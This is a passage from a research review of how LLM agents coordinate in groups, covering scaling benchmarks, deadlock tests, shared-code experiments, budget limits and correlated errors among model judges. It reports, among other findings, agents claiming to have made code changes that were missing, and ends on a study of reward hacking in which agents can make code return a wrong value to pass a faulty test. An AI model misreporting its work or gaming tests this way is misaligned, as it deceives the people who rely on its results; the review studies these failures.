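A count of failures in groups cannot show whether one agent would have done better alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this directly. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, the agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
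- In a centralized group, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized group, all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets the subagents exchange some messages directly.

Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same in every case. One model was missing from two benchmarks, so there were 260 combinations. The table shows the average success of single agents and the relative change for two of the four groups.

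| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent read the news about a merger, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work sequentially and ran out of budget before it had gathered enough information.

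The Minecraft tasks went wrong because the work could not be usefully divided. To craft a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work to do. Messages between the agents used up tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the crafting agent needed.

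Over all six benchmarks, an orchestrated group succeeded about as often as a single agent (46.3% against 46.6%) but took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. Hybrid groups took 44.3 turns and did slightly worse. They also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in groups that communicated only through the orchestrator.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a group stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but it is less secure than that because the term that measures it in their statistical model, the combined effect of single-agent success and group size, did not pass their stricter tests. Those tests did support the simpler result that groups do better where single agents also do better. The office tasks are an exception to the 45% rule, since decentralized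 groups gained 5.6% there although single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but those used only 20 tasks each, so any single comparison is rough.

Their figures for how much groups "amplify" errors, 17.2 times for independent groups and 4.4 times for orchestrated ones, are easy to misread. The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Groups failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

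The best group size is also uncertain. In a smaller test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total token use kept rising as agents were added. Token use per agent does not measure the quality of the resulting website.

### A piece of the data for each agent

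Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, put LLM agents in the position of Nilsson's sensor stations, where each has only part of the data. They divided the input for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents and gave none of them a special role. The tasks came in three levels:

1. To find the largest number, each agent can send its own largest number to one collector.
2. To compute running totals, each agent needs the total from the agent before it.
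3. To sort a list, an agent may need numbers from any of the others.

Testing three open models and three ways of communicating brought the total to 1,620 experiments. For comparison, a single agent received all the data at once. The table shows the success rates for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent's rate first in each cell and the group's second.

| Agents in the group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
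|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 82% | 90% / 62% | 80% / 41% |
| 10 | 77% / 51% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 9% |
| 50 | 33% / 18% | 30% / 6% | 27% / 0% |

The single agent also does worse further down the table because the amount of data grows with the size of the group. It still beat the group every time, and its lead was generally larger where the agents depended more on one another.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. In one search for the largest number, 20 agents sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, which is close to the ideal pattern. At the third level, however, an agent that became the collector in this way made the results worse because it received more data than it could handle, the kind of overload Davis and Smith had feared.

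The scoring is harsh because every agent must end up with the whole answer, while in the shop only the orchestrator needs it. An ordinary program could also do all 30 tasks perfectly. The experiments therefore measure how well LLM agents combine scattered information and are a poor guide to how useful a well-designed orchestrator would be.

### Anthropic's researchers and Cognition's programmers

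In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product that answers research questions with several Claude agents. A lead agent directs subagents that search at the same time. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi Agent Research Systems with Claude*, this system beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests of research tasks.

The multi-agent system also used far more tokens. Arize's *Evaluating the Hype* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. ZenML adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens. When Kim and colleagues held the token budget equal, the best kind of group gained only 9.2% on web research. Observatory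 Agent Phenomenology reports a similar finding by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford, that single agents match groups on reasoning when both have the same computing power.

Equal budgets are not entirely fair to groups, though. Anthropic recommended groups for, among other uses, information too large for a single context window, and a single agent can't make good use of an equal budget there because its window is too small. Anthropic also recommended groups for work with many complicated tools, whereas Kim and colleagues warn against them for such work. Their own data are inconclusive. On the office benchmark, which had 16 tools, the four kinds of group ranged from 11% worse than a single agent to 6% better.

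Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such systems in "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the article's two principles: agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages, and "actions carry implicit decisions", which do damage when they conflict. In the shop, the database and page subagents made conflicting implicit decisions about what a closed account was. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Walden Yan, who wrote the article, compared splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone.

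The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they describe subagents that do different work. Research subagents mostly read, so if two of them read the same page, the company pays twice but neither spoils the other's work. Coding subagents can spoil each other's work because they change files that other subagents rely on.

Cognition revised its position in April 2026, saying that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes Cognition's designs: a second agent reviews the code, a small, fast model consults a larger one on hard problems, and a manager agent delegates work to others. According to gu-log, the reviewer starts with a clean context and finds about two bugs in each proposed change, roughly 58% of them severe. This is an exception to Cognition's first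 principle, because the reviewer is useful partly for not having followed the coding agent's reasoning. Durfee and colleagues had similarly wanted nodes to check results by deriving them again.

Anthropic has also become more selective about when to use several agents. A later guide, as summarised by gu-log, limits them to side tasks that would clutter the main agent's context, work that can run in parallel, and work that needs specialists. Cognition's single-writer design would be compatible with any of these uses.

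### Independent parts and coupled parts

Kim and colleagues' experiments support Smith's condition that subtasks should be nearly independent. They gave each benchmark a complexity score, meant to capture how far later steps depend on earlier ones and how hard the tasks are. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42, yet an orchestrator raised success by 81% in financial analysis and halved it in Minecraft. The results differed because the parts of the financial analysis could proceed separately, while those of the Minecraft tasks could not. In *Silo-Bench*, too, groups lost the most performance on tasks where every agent might need data from every other.

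The problem and its remedy both carry over to LLM orchestrators. A designer should split a job only when the parts depend little on one another, and otherwise give it to one agent. But the two nearly identical scores show that such jobs are still hard to recognise in advance. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations held back from it, compared with 20% for a random choice, but to use it a designer must already know how well a single agent does on that kind of task.

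Sandholm's haulage agents traded deliveries in packages when the cost of one depended on another. Cognition's single writer takes this grouping to an extreme by giving one agent all the edits. Sandholm grouped deliveries to avoid paying for the same trip twice, while Cognition groups edits to avoid conflicting decisions. In the shop example, the orchestrator could give the database change and the login check to one subagent and the tests to another. The first subagent would then have the information that a closed account still has a record when it writes the login check.

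This remedy probably carries over too, but the evidence is thinner. It consists of one company's experience and comparisons between a single agent and a group. None of these experiments bundled the parts of one job in different ways, as Sandholm did. A package also has to be small enough for one agent to handle well, a limit that Sandholm's trucks did not have in the same form. As the data in *Silo-Bench* grew fiftyfold, the single agent's success on the hardest tasks fell from 80% to 10%.

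### Uninformative replies

Smith's nodes could leave a manager without any reply. LLM subagents seldom fail to reply to an orchestrator, but the reply may be just as hard to interpret as silence. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a phone agent knew the required username format but did not tell the supervisor agent, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. Repeating the login attempts was the same mistake as repeating an announcement that no node is eligible to answer. A refusal that stated the reason would have ended the repeated attempts.

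Smith's remedy, a reply that gives the reason, applies to LLM orchestrators only where ordinary code can determine that reason. A program can report that a subagent is still running, that a tool returned an error, or that a list of recruits is in the wrong format. But to reply INELIGIBLE, the agent itself has to recognise that it lacks something, and an orchestrator cannot rely on its subagents to do so, even if it invites them to refuse. Cemri and colleagues found agents proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking in 6.8% of the failures they counted.

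### Whether LLM agents know what they can do

The closest evidence on whether LLM agents could describe their abilities accurately in a bid is how well they judge their own progress. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs and found that in 37% of them, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent had contacted 28 of 100 when it answered 208, but the correct answer was 114. Agents did some form of checking in over 95% of runs, whether or not the run succeeded, so an orchestrator would learn almost nothing from a subagent's report that it had checked its work. The agents Cemri and colleagues studied sometimes carried on after the task was finished and sometimes stopped too early.

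A bid requires a different judgement, because an agent makes it before it has seen the work. A direct test would have models bid on a set of tasks and then do them all, and would compare the results with the bids. Neither study did this, and newer models may judge themselves better than the models tested. On the present evidence, LLM orchestrators face inaccurate bids just as earlier multi-agent systems did, but they can't rely, as those systems did, on honest bidders to describe themselves correctly.

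Measured results are a better basis for choosing a model. Kim and colleagues first described each model by a general index of intelligence, then by its average success when working alone on their six benchmarks. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.45), and average success predicted the results of new combinations somewhat better. This favours Marsh's situational trust, which an agent bases on similar past jobs, over a general reputation for capability.

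Such records could also help decide which model gets which role. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in orchestrated groups for web research. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the first arrangement also beat a group in which every agent was strong, 42% to 32%, but with OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing made orchestrated groups worse. A designer would therefore have to test the models being considered on the kind of job they will do, which is more work than collecting bids.

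## 2025 to 2026: waiting, handoffs and broken promises among LLM agents

After an orchestrator assigns work, its subagents may still have to share files, wait for one another and rely on each other's reports. Recent experiments test whether LLM agents can do this, and several reuse problems and remedies from older multi-agent research.

### Five philosophers and five forks

Computer scientists have explained deadlock since the 1960s with a puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a second fork and nobody can eat.

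*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has an LLM play each philosopher. At every step, a philosopher sees its own two forks and picks one up, puts down what it holds, or waits. A philosopher with both forks eats and then releases them automatically. The instructions name the puzzle and warn about deadlock. Each model played 20 or 30 runs of up to 30 steps with all five philosophers moving at once, and the same number with them taking turns. The table shows how often the runs ended in deadlock when the philosophers could not talk.

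| Model | Moving at once | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Random moves did at least as well as every model. Five copies of one model with almost identical instructions tend to reach for the same side at the same time, much as identical agents all join the shorter queue. Choosing at random makes their moves differ, and moving in turn puts each philosopher in a different situation.

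"Deadlock" is defined rather broadly here. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down. It also counts if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough, which is how Claude Opus 4.5 failed when moving in turn. It waited in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, so the fix would be to make it wait less often rather than to add a way to break circular waits.

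### Three rounds of talk or one rule

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini, which had deadlocked most often. With one round of messages before each move, the deadlock rate stayed at 87%. With three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 runs, and with five rounds there was one in 20. The researchers argue that one round is too little for the philosophers to settle on different plans, even though they see one another's messages before they move. Even with three rounds, the philosophers' moves matched their stated intentions only 76% of the time, though some mismatches may reflect plans they revised in a later round.

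Adding one paragraph of instructions worked as well as three rounds of discussion, which needed four to five times as many model calls. Under these instructions, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Some neighbours then reach first for the same fork, and the one who misses it waits empty-handed, which leaves another fork free. This prevents circular wait, the last of Coffman and colleagues' four conditions for deadlock. All 20 runs were free of deadlock and produced exactly the same number of meals per step, so the agents seem to have followed the rule closely. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. A program that hands out the forks and enforces the order could reduce that rate to zero.

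The researchers tested these changes only on Gemini, and under identical conditions GPT-5.2 deadlocked clearly less often. Their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines whether agents deadlock is therefore too strong. But their result does show that an old rule can work when it is written as a sentence in the agents' instructions.

### Cursor's shared file

Agents on a real project followed instructions less reliably. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) described how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

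Agents held the lock too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire it when they already had it, and some changed the file without taking it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents produced only as much as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Most of these faults were familiar from operating systems. If an agent can write to the file without holding the lock, locking is a convention that nothing enforces. A lock program that controlled all access to the file would have prevented such writes, though it would still have needed a rule for when to take a lock back from an agent that had stopped responding.

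Cursor switched to optimistic concurrency control, in which any agent may read a file, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust because agents no longer had to remember to release locks. However, they now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard parts, and work continued without progress. This is closer to livelock, or to SharedPlans' problem of a task that nobody adopts, than to deadlock.

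Cursor found that a hierarchy worked. Planners explore the code and create tasks, sometimes with the help of subplanners, and workers complete the tasks without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, but removed it because it became a bottleneck. Willison (2026) compared the hierarchy to Claude Code's subagents.

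In about a week, agents organised this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the company's chief executive saying it "kind of works". Lin does not compare the agents with a smaller group or a single agent, so the account is better evidence of what broke than of how efficient the final design was.

Cursor's account and DPBench suggest that deadlock and the method for preventing it both carry over to LLM agents, and that prevention is safest when ordinary code enforces the order. Neither tests deadlock detection. Chandy and colleagues' probes should still work for locks, but their version for messages needs agents that can report whom they are waiting for, and it remains untested here whether LLM agents can do that.

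Breaking a deadlock has become harder. The standard solution is to stop one of the agents, after which a database can undo that agent's unfinished changes. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an LLM agent may already have changed the outside world in ways the system cannot reverse. If the test subagent has emailed real customers, stopping it frees the test server but does not recall the emails, and its replacement may send them again.

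### Two programmers in separate rooms

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cooperate without a manager. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each build one new feature. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the project, but the agents can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge both sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

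Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, some drop would be expected because there was more to get right. But if every feature had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

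The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages but succeeded no more often than pairs that could not exchange them. Messages reduced conflicts between edits. When an agent began by sending a plan, 29% of runs had such a conflict, compared with 52% otherwise. Successful pairs also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But agreeing on who edits which lines is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. The shop's database and page subagents failed in the same way.

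### What became of the promises

In another run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. After the merge, the check was missing. The other agent had relied on the report because it couldn't see its partner's copy of the code.

Khatua and colleagues did not count how many promises agents kept, so there is no rate of broken promises. They read 50 failed runs and assigned the causes to three groups:

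- In 42%, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or the two never made a promise that the other could check.
- In 26%, the communication itself failed, for example because an agent did not answer a direct question.

Joint persistent goals deal mainly with the duty to tell a teammate. In the largest group of failures, the teammate had been told but didn't use the information. Levesque and colleagues' agents updated their beliefs when they received a message, and designers of older programs could code that update directly. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training makes LLMs wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner in a separate workspace.

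In a few successful runs, both agents explicitly accepted a division of the work, or one proposed two complete plans and the other chose between them. STEAM's pilots similarly had to confirm before a joint activity began.

Newer systems have reduced the loss. *Relic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair organised by Relic on 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the rise from 13 to 28 shows that organising the pair better can remove most or all of the loss without a stronger model.

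Stronger models also seem to help. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning by agents in simulated physical settings. Average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, but GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) found that the most capable models worked with unfamiliar partners better than earlier methods did in the cooperative games Overcooked V2 and Yokai, though not generally in Hanabi. These games have fixed rules and goals, unlike a discussion about what a software feature should do.

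Some designers prefer to rely less on promises. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the work as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will work at the same time. It also orders the merges so that an agent that changes an interface merges before the agents that use it. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare what they intend to change and makes those declarations enforceable, but its main test on CooperBench was still only planned. Both approaches resemble social laws. They would have helped the shop if the plan had listed the "closed" mark as a dependency of the login page.

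LLM agents have the problem that joint commitment was meant to solve, but the remedy only partly works for them. Jennings and Mamdani's agents saved effort because their code made them report when they abandoned the work. An LLM agent instructed to do the same may report something false, and its partner may ignore a true report. Software can recover some of what the coded rule provided by requiring a confirmation before work begins and a test result before anyone relies on a claim.

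### The power to send work back

An orchestrator can tell a subagent to redo work that may be wrong. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this helps by having two kinds of team write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product details and customer reviews. Each kind of team wrote one report per laptop, for a total of 86.

Every team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same tools and the same worker prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 were randomly assigned to these roles, and the assignment was the same for both reports on a given laptop. In the flat team, the manager passed work forward and could only comment. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject an agent's work and order a revision, at most twice per report.

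The same five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher for usefulness (an average of 4.72 compared with 4.62) and clarity, although the clarity result depended on which judges the researchers included. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

Reports from the hierarchical runs were not longer than those from the flat runs, but they contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". This difference appeared only after the first draft. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of its text and added qualifications instead of reconsidering the analysis. The 11 hierarchical runs in which the manager never sent anything back were no worse than the matching flat runs.

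The effect on quality is small and may partly reflect the judges' taste. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's in only 21 of 39 choices. More hedging could also be more accurate, which can't be determined by counting words. The teams also differed in what their managers read, since the hierarchical manager reviewed the whole shared record after each step and the flat one read only the latest output. The comparison of first and second drafts avoids this problem, so it is the strongest part of the study.

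Agachan and colleagues recommend sending work back only when a check fails. Their own experiment could not test this because 85 of the 86 reports had every listed specification right, but the advice fits Cemri and colleagues' finding that a check against the task's overall aim improved ChatDev. In the shop, a failed test gives the page subagent something specific to fix, whereas a general request to improve the page may only produce more cautious comments in the code.

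### Agent Contracts and the eleven-day conversation

Orders to revise can also continue indefinitely. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with no limit on time or spending, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, until the company received a bill for $47,000.

Their framework is named after the contract net, Smith's protocol for deciding who should do a task, but an agent contract limits the resources an agent may use while doing the task. It has seven parts: the input, the required output, the permitted skills, the resource budget, the time limit, the success criteria and the stopping conditions. An external program checks the agent's resource use after every action and halts the agent if it exceeds a limit.

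The subagents' budgets cannot add up to more than their orchestrator's. Suppose the shop's orchestrator has 100,000 tokens. It might keep 10,000 in reserve and give each of its three subagents 30,000. If the page subagent finishes after using 22,000, the other 8,000 return to a shared pool that the test subagent can use.

In the main test, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With contracts, average token use fell from 34,606 to 3,461. Success also fell, from 60% to 53%, which could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds instead of six and received updates on their remaining budget, so the test is better evidence for limits in general than for the seven-part contract. In another test, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

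The program receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one that breaks the limit. It halted one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after the agent had used 56,000.

The problem of stuck agents carries over from earlier multi-agent systems to LLM agents, and so do two remedies, timeouts and budgets. Both work without the agent's cooperation and can end a livelock without detecting it. As in earlier systems, however, a limit cannot distinguish a stuck agent from a slow one, and halting an agent leaves its task unfinished, possibly with only half its edits made.

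### Promises that belong to companies

A budget does not ensure that an agent keeps its promises. In Wang and colleagues' Collaboration Contracts, software records the promises that companies' agents make to each other. The company owes the promised delivery or payment, so the obligation survives if the agent restarts or the company switches to another model. An agreement stays in force until every company whose consent is needed has confirmed the exact text of the new one. The software then replaces the old agreement in a single step.

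The check for forgotten promises worked well in the challenge cases, but agents did worse with a related safeguard, which kept conditional promises on the list even before their conditions were met, such as a payment due only after delivery. Agents reached the correct outcome in 1 of 50 challenge cases with this safeguard and in 10 of 50 without it. The records are not detailed enough to tell whether the safeguard blocked legitimate progress or whether running without it allowed unsafe shortcuts.

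In a follow-up, all 40 runs that tested this safeguard failed. The agents requested a confirmation that named the buyer for a new freight charge, but most of their draft agreements then named the transport company as the party owed the money. The software rejected the mismatch, and the simulation did not allow a corrected confirmation.

Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of the software on 477 cases, and both produced correct results in only 11%. With the first version, agents tried to bring an agreement into force in 294 cases and succeeded in 19. The attempts often failed because a company's confirmation was missing. These agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion parameters, and stronger models might manage the procedure better.

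In one complete run, three agents made an agreement, amended it after a road closure, delivered the goods and closed the deal. The researchers had developed the system on this case and stopped after it succeeded. The first agreement took effect at time 64 with a delivery deadline of 65, although transport took two units of time. The software checked only that the deadline was in the future, so it recorded a promise nobody could keep. The buyer later waived the delay.

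Public promises can therefore also be used to record and check what LLM agents are obliged to do, if someone can observe the result. The evidence that LLM agents can negotiate such promises reliably is still weak.

### Can a deleted agent be committed?

An LLM agent can be committed to a goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense as long as its promise remains in its context. If the context fills up and a summary omits the promise, the agent stops pursuing the goal without believing that it is achieved, impossible or pointless. It also can't fulfil a duty to warn its partner, because it no longer has any record of the promise.

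Deleting a subagent causes less trouble if its promise ends with its task. A subagent that reports "the login check is unfinished" before it disappears has told its team, which is all that joint commitment requires. But if it promised to fix whatever the tests found later, it won't be there to do so. Penalties don't solve this either. Ye and Tan note that penalties suit agents that persist, so their framework just halts an LLM agent and places accountability on how the orchestrator allocates resources.

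If a promise has to outlast the subagent, the orchestrator, the company that runs it, or some other party that will still be there must be responsible for keeping it. The promise must also be recorded outside any one context. Another subagent can then take over the work, as a new employee takes over a predecessor's orders. On this view, the subagent acts on someone else's commitment, much as Friday committed its user to give a presentation.

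The record of a promise should keep its original wording. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the meaning of messages between LLM agents can drift over several exchanges even when no single step contains an obvious error, and that this problem has no equivalent in older theories of coordination. For example, a promise to "disable the account but keep its invoices" could become "remove the account" after a few summaries.

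Keeping agents running for longer would not be enough. Cursor regularly restarts its agents because they drift off course during long runs, and CooperBench's agents broke promises while they were still running.

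## 2025 to 2026: when LLM agents believe and imitate one another

Agents in CooperBench often ignored true reports from their partners. Agents that discuss a question until they agree can fail in the opposite way, by adopting an answer because the others gave it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how such discussions go wrong.

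### Debates that end in the wrong answer

The study used 7,300 tasks from eight sets of questions, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Teams of three, five or seven agents used open models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In most tasks outside programming, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. Then, for up to five rounds, it saw the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations and could revise its own answer. If the agents never agreed, a moderator usually chose from their final answers.

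The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round. Pitre and colleagues had a language model label the errors in these 3,211 discussions, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200. The researchers sorted the errors into six categories, and most discussions contained several kinds. The table, which leaves out programming, compares failed discussions with 500 that ended in the right answer.

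| Category | What goes wrong | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A correction or disagreement appears, but the group does not repair its answer | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | The agents agree too early or drift to a wrong answer | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | The moderator, roles or turn-taking cause the failure or make it worse | 14% | 53% |
| Use of evidence | Agents miss, misread or ignore evidence | 39% | 38% |
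| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or draws an invalid conclusion | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents contribute little, or do not share or challenge information | 35% | 18% |

Mistakes in reasoning and evidence were about as common in successful discussions as in failed ones, so Pitre and colleagues conclude that whether the group recovers matters most. This is partly true by definition, since any group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover. The labelling model also had the outcome for the failed discussions but not for the successful ones.

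Their counts of how answers changed are less circular. After the first round, the majority was wrong in 61% of tasks, and discussion corrected about a third of these. When the majority started out right, discussion made it wrong only about 9% of the time. Overall, the share of right answers rose from 39% to 56%. Ethics questions were the only category where discussion did more harm than good, turning a right majority wrong in 12% of tasks and correcting a wrong one in 3%.

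Giving agents access to evidence seems to help more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents look up the documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. With three agents, a minority that began with the right answer prevailed in 8% of tasks and lost in 11%. With seven, it prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 18%. A larger team is more likely to include at least one agent with the right answer, which could explain why correct minorities lost more often but not why they prevailed less often.

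New errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. The agents also grew more confident as they talked, especially when they were wrong. Their stated confidence rose by about 10 points out of 100, to 89, in discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by about 6 points, to 93, in the others.

The vehicle-tracking stations of the 1980s had a similar problem when a neighbour's highly rated but false track distracted them. A station could weigh a neighbour's result by its rating, but that remedy does not carry over to these LLM agents, because the confidence they reported barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Giving agents different evidence still looks worthwhile. So does Durfee and colleagues' advice to let a node disagree with the network, though Pitre and colleagues recommend protecting dissent without having tested it. Several of their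 models were small and old by late 2026, and stronger ones may give way to other agents less easily.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors by communicating. In their example, five agents with different jobs in a fraud detection system are all variants of one model. A fraudster finds wording that the model misreads, and all five approve the transaction.

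Suppose three agents check the online shop's login page. Each answers "pass" or "fail" and is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the agents always make the same errors, the vote corrects none of them, and the rate stays at 20%.

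Shared errors make agreement even more misleading. When three checkers err independently, all are right 51.2% of the time and all are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. When they share all their errors, every verdict is unanimous and 20% of verdicts are wrong.

Different models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

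9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 68% for the average one, so voting can help someone who doesn't know which model is best. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

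If the shop's three checkers made one shared judgment 39% of the time and judged independently otherwise, their errors would have the same correlation. The majority would then be wrong 14% of the time, and when all three agreed, they would be wrong about 12% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

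Using checkers from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider when they judged other models' answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and another kind of automated judge. Looking for contradictions reveals an error when a model asserts both a claim and its opposite, but as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an error produces no contradiction when all the models hold it consistently.

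Durfee and colleagues advised against having two nodes with the same data and expertise do the same work. The problem and the advice both still apply to LLM agents, but agents with different expertise are now harder to find. Cognition's code reviewer starts with a clean context, which protects it from the coding agent's reasoning but not from errors that both models learned in training. Running the login page gives the orchestrator evidence that doesn't come from a model's opinion. But if the test subagent also believes that closing an account deletes its record, it will write a test that misses the fault.

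### A teammate's cheat

Agents can pick up bad conduct from one another as well as wrong answers. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

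Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making the code return the wrong value.

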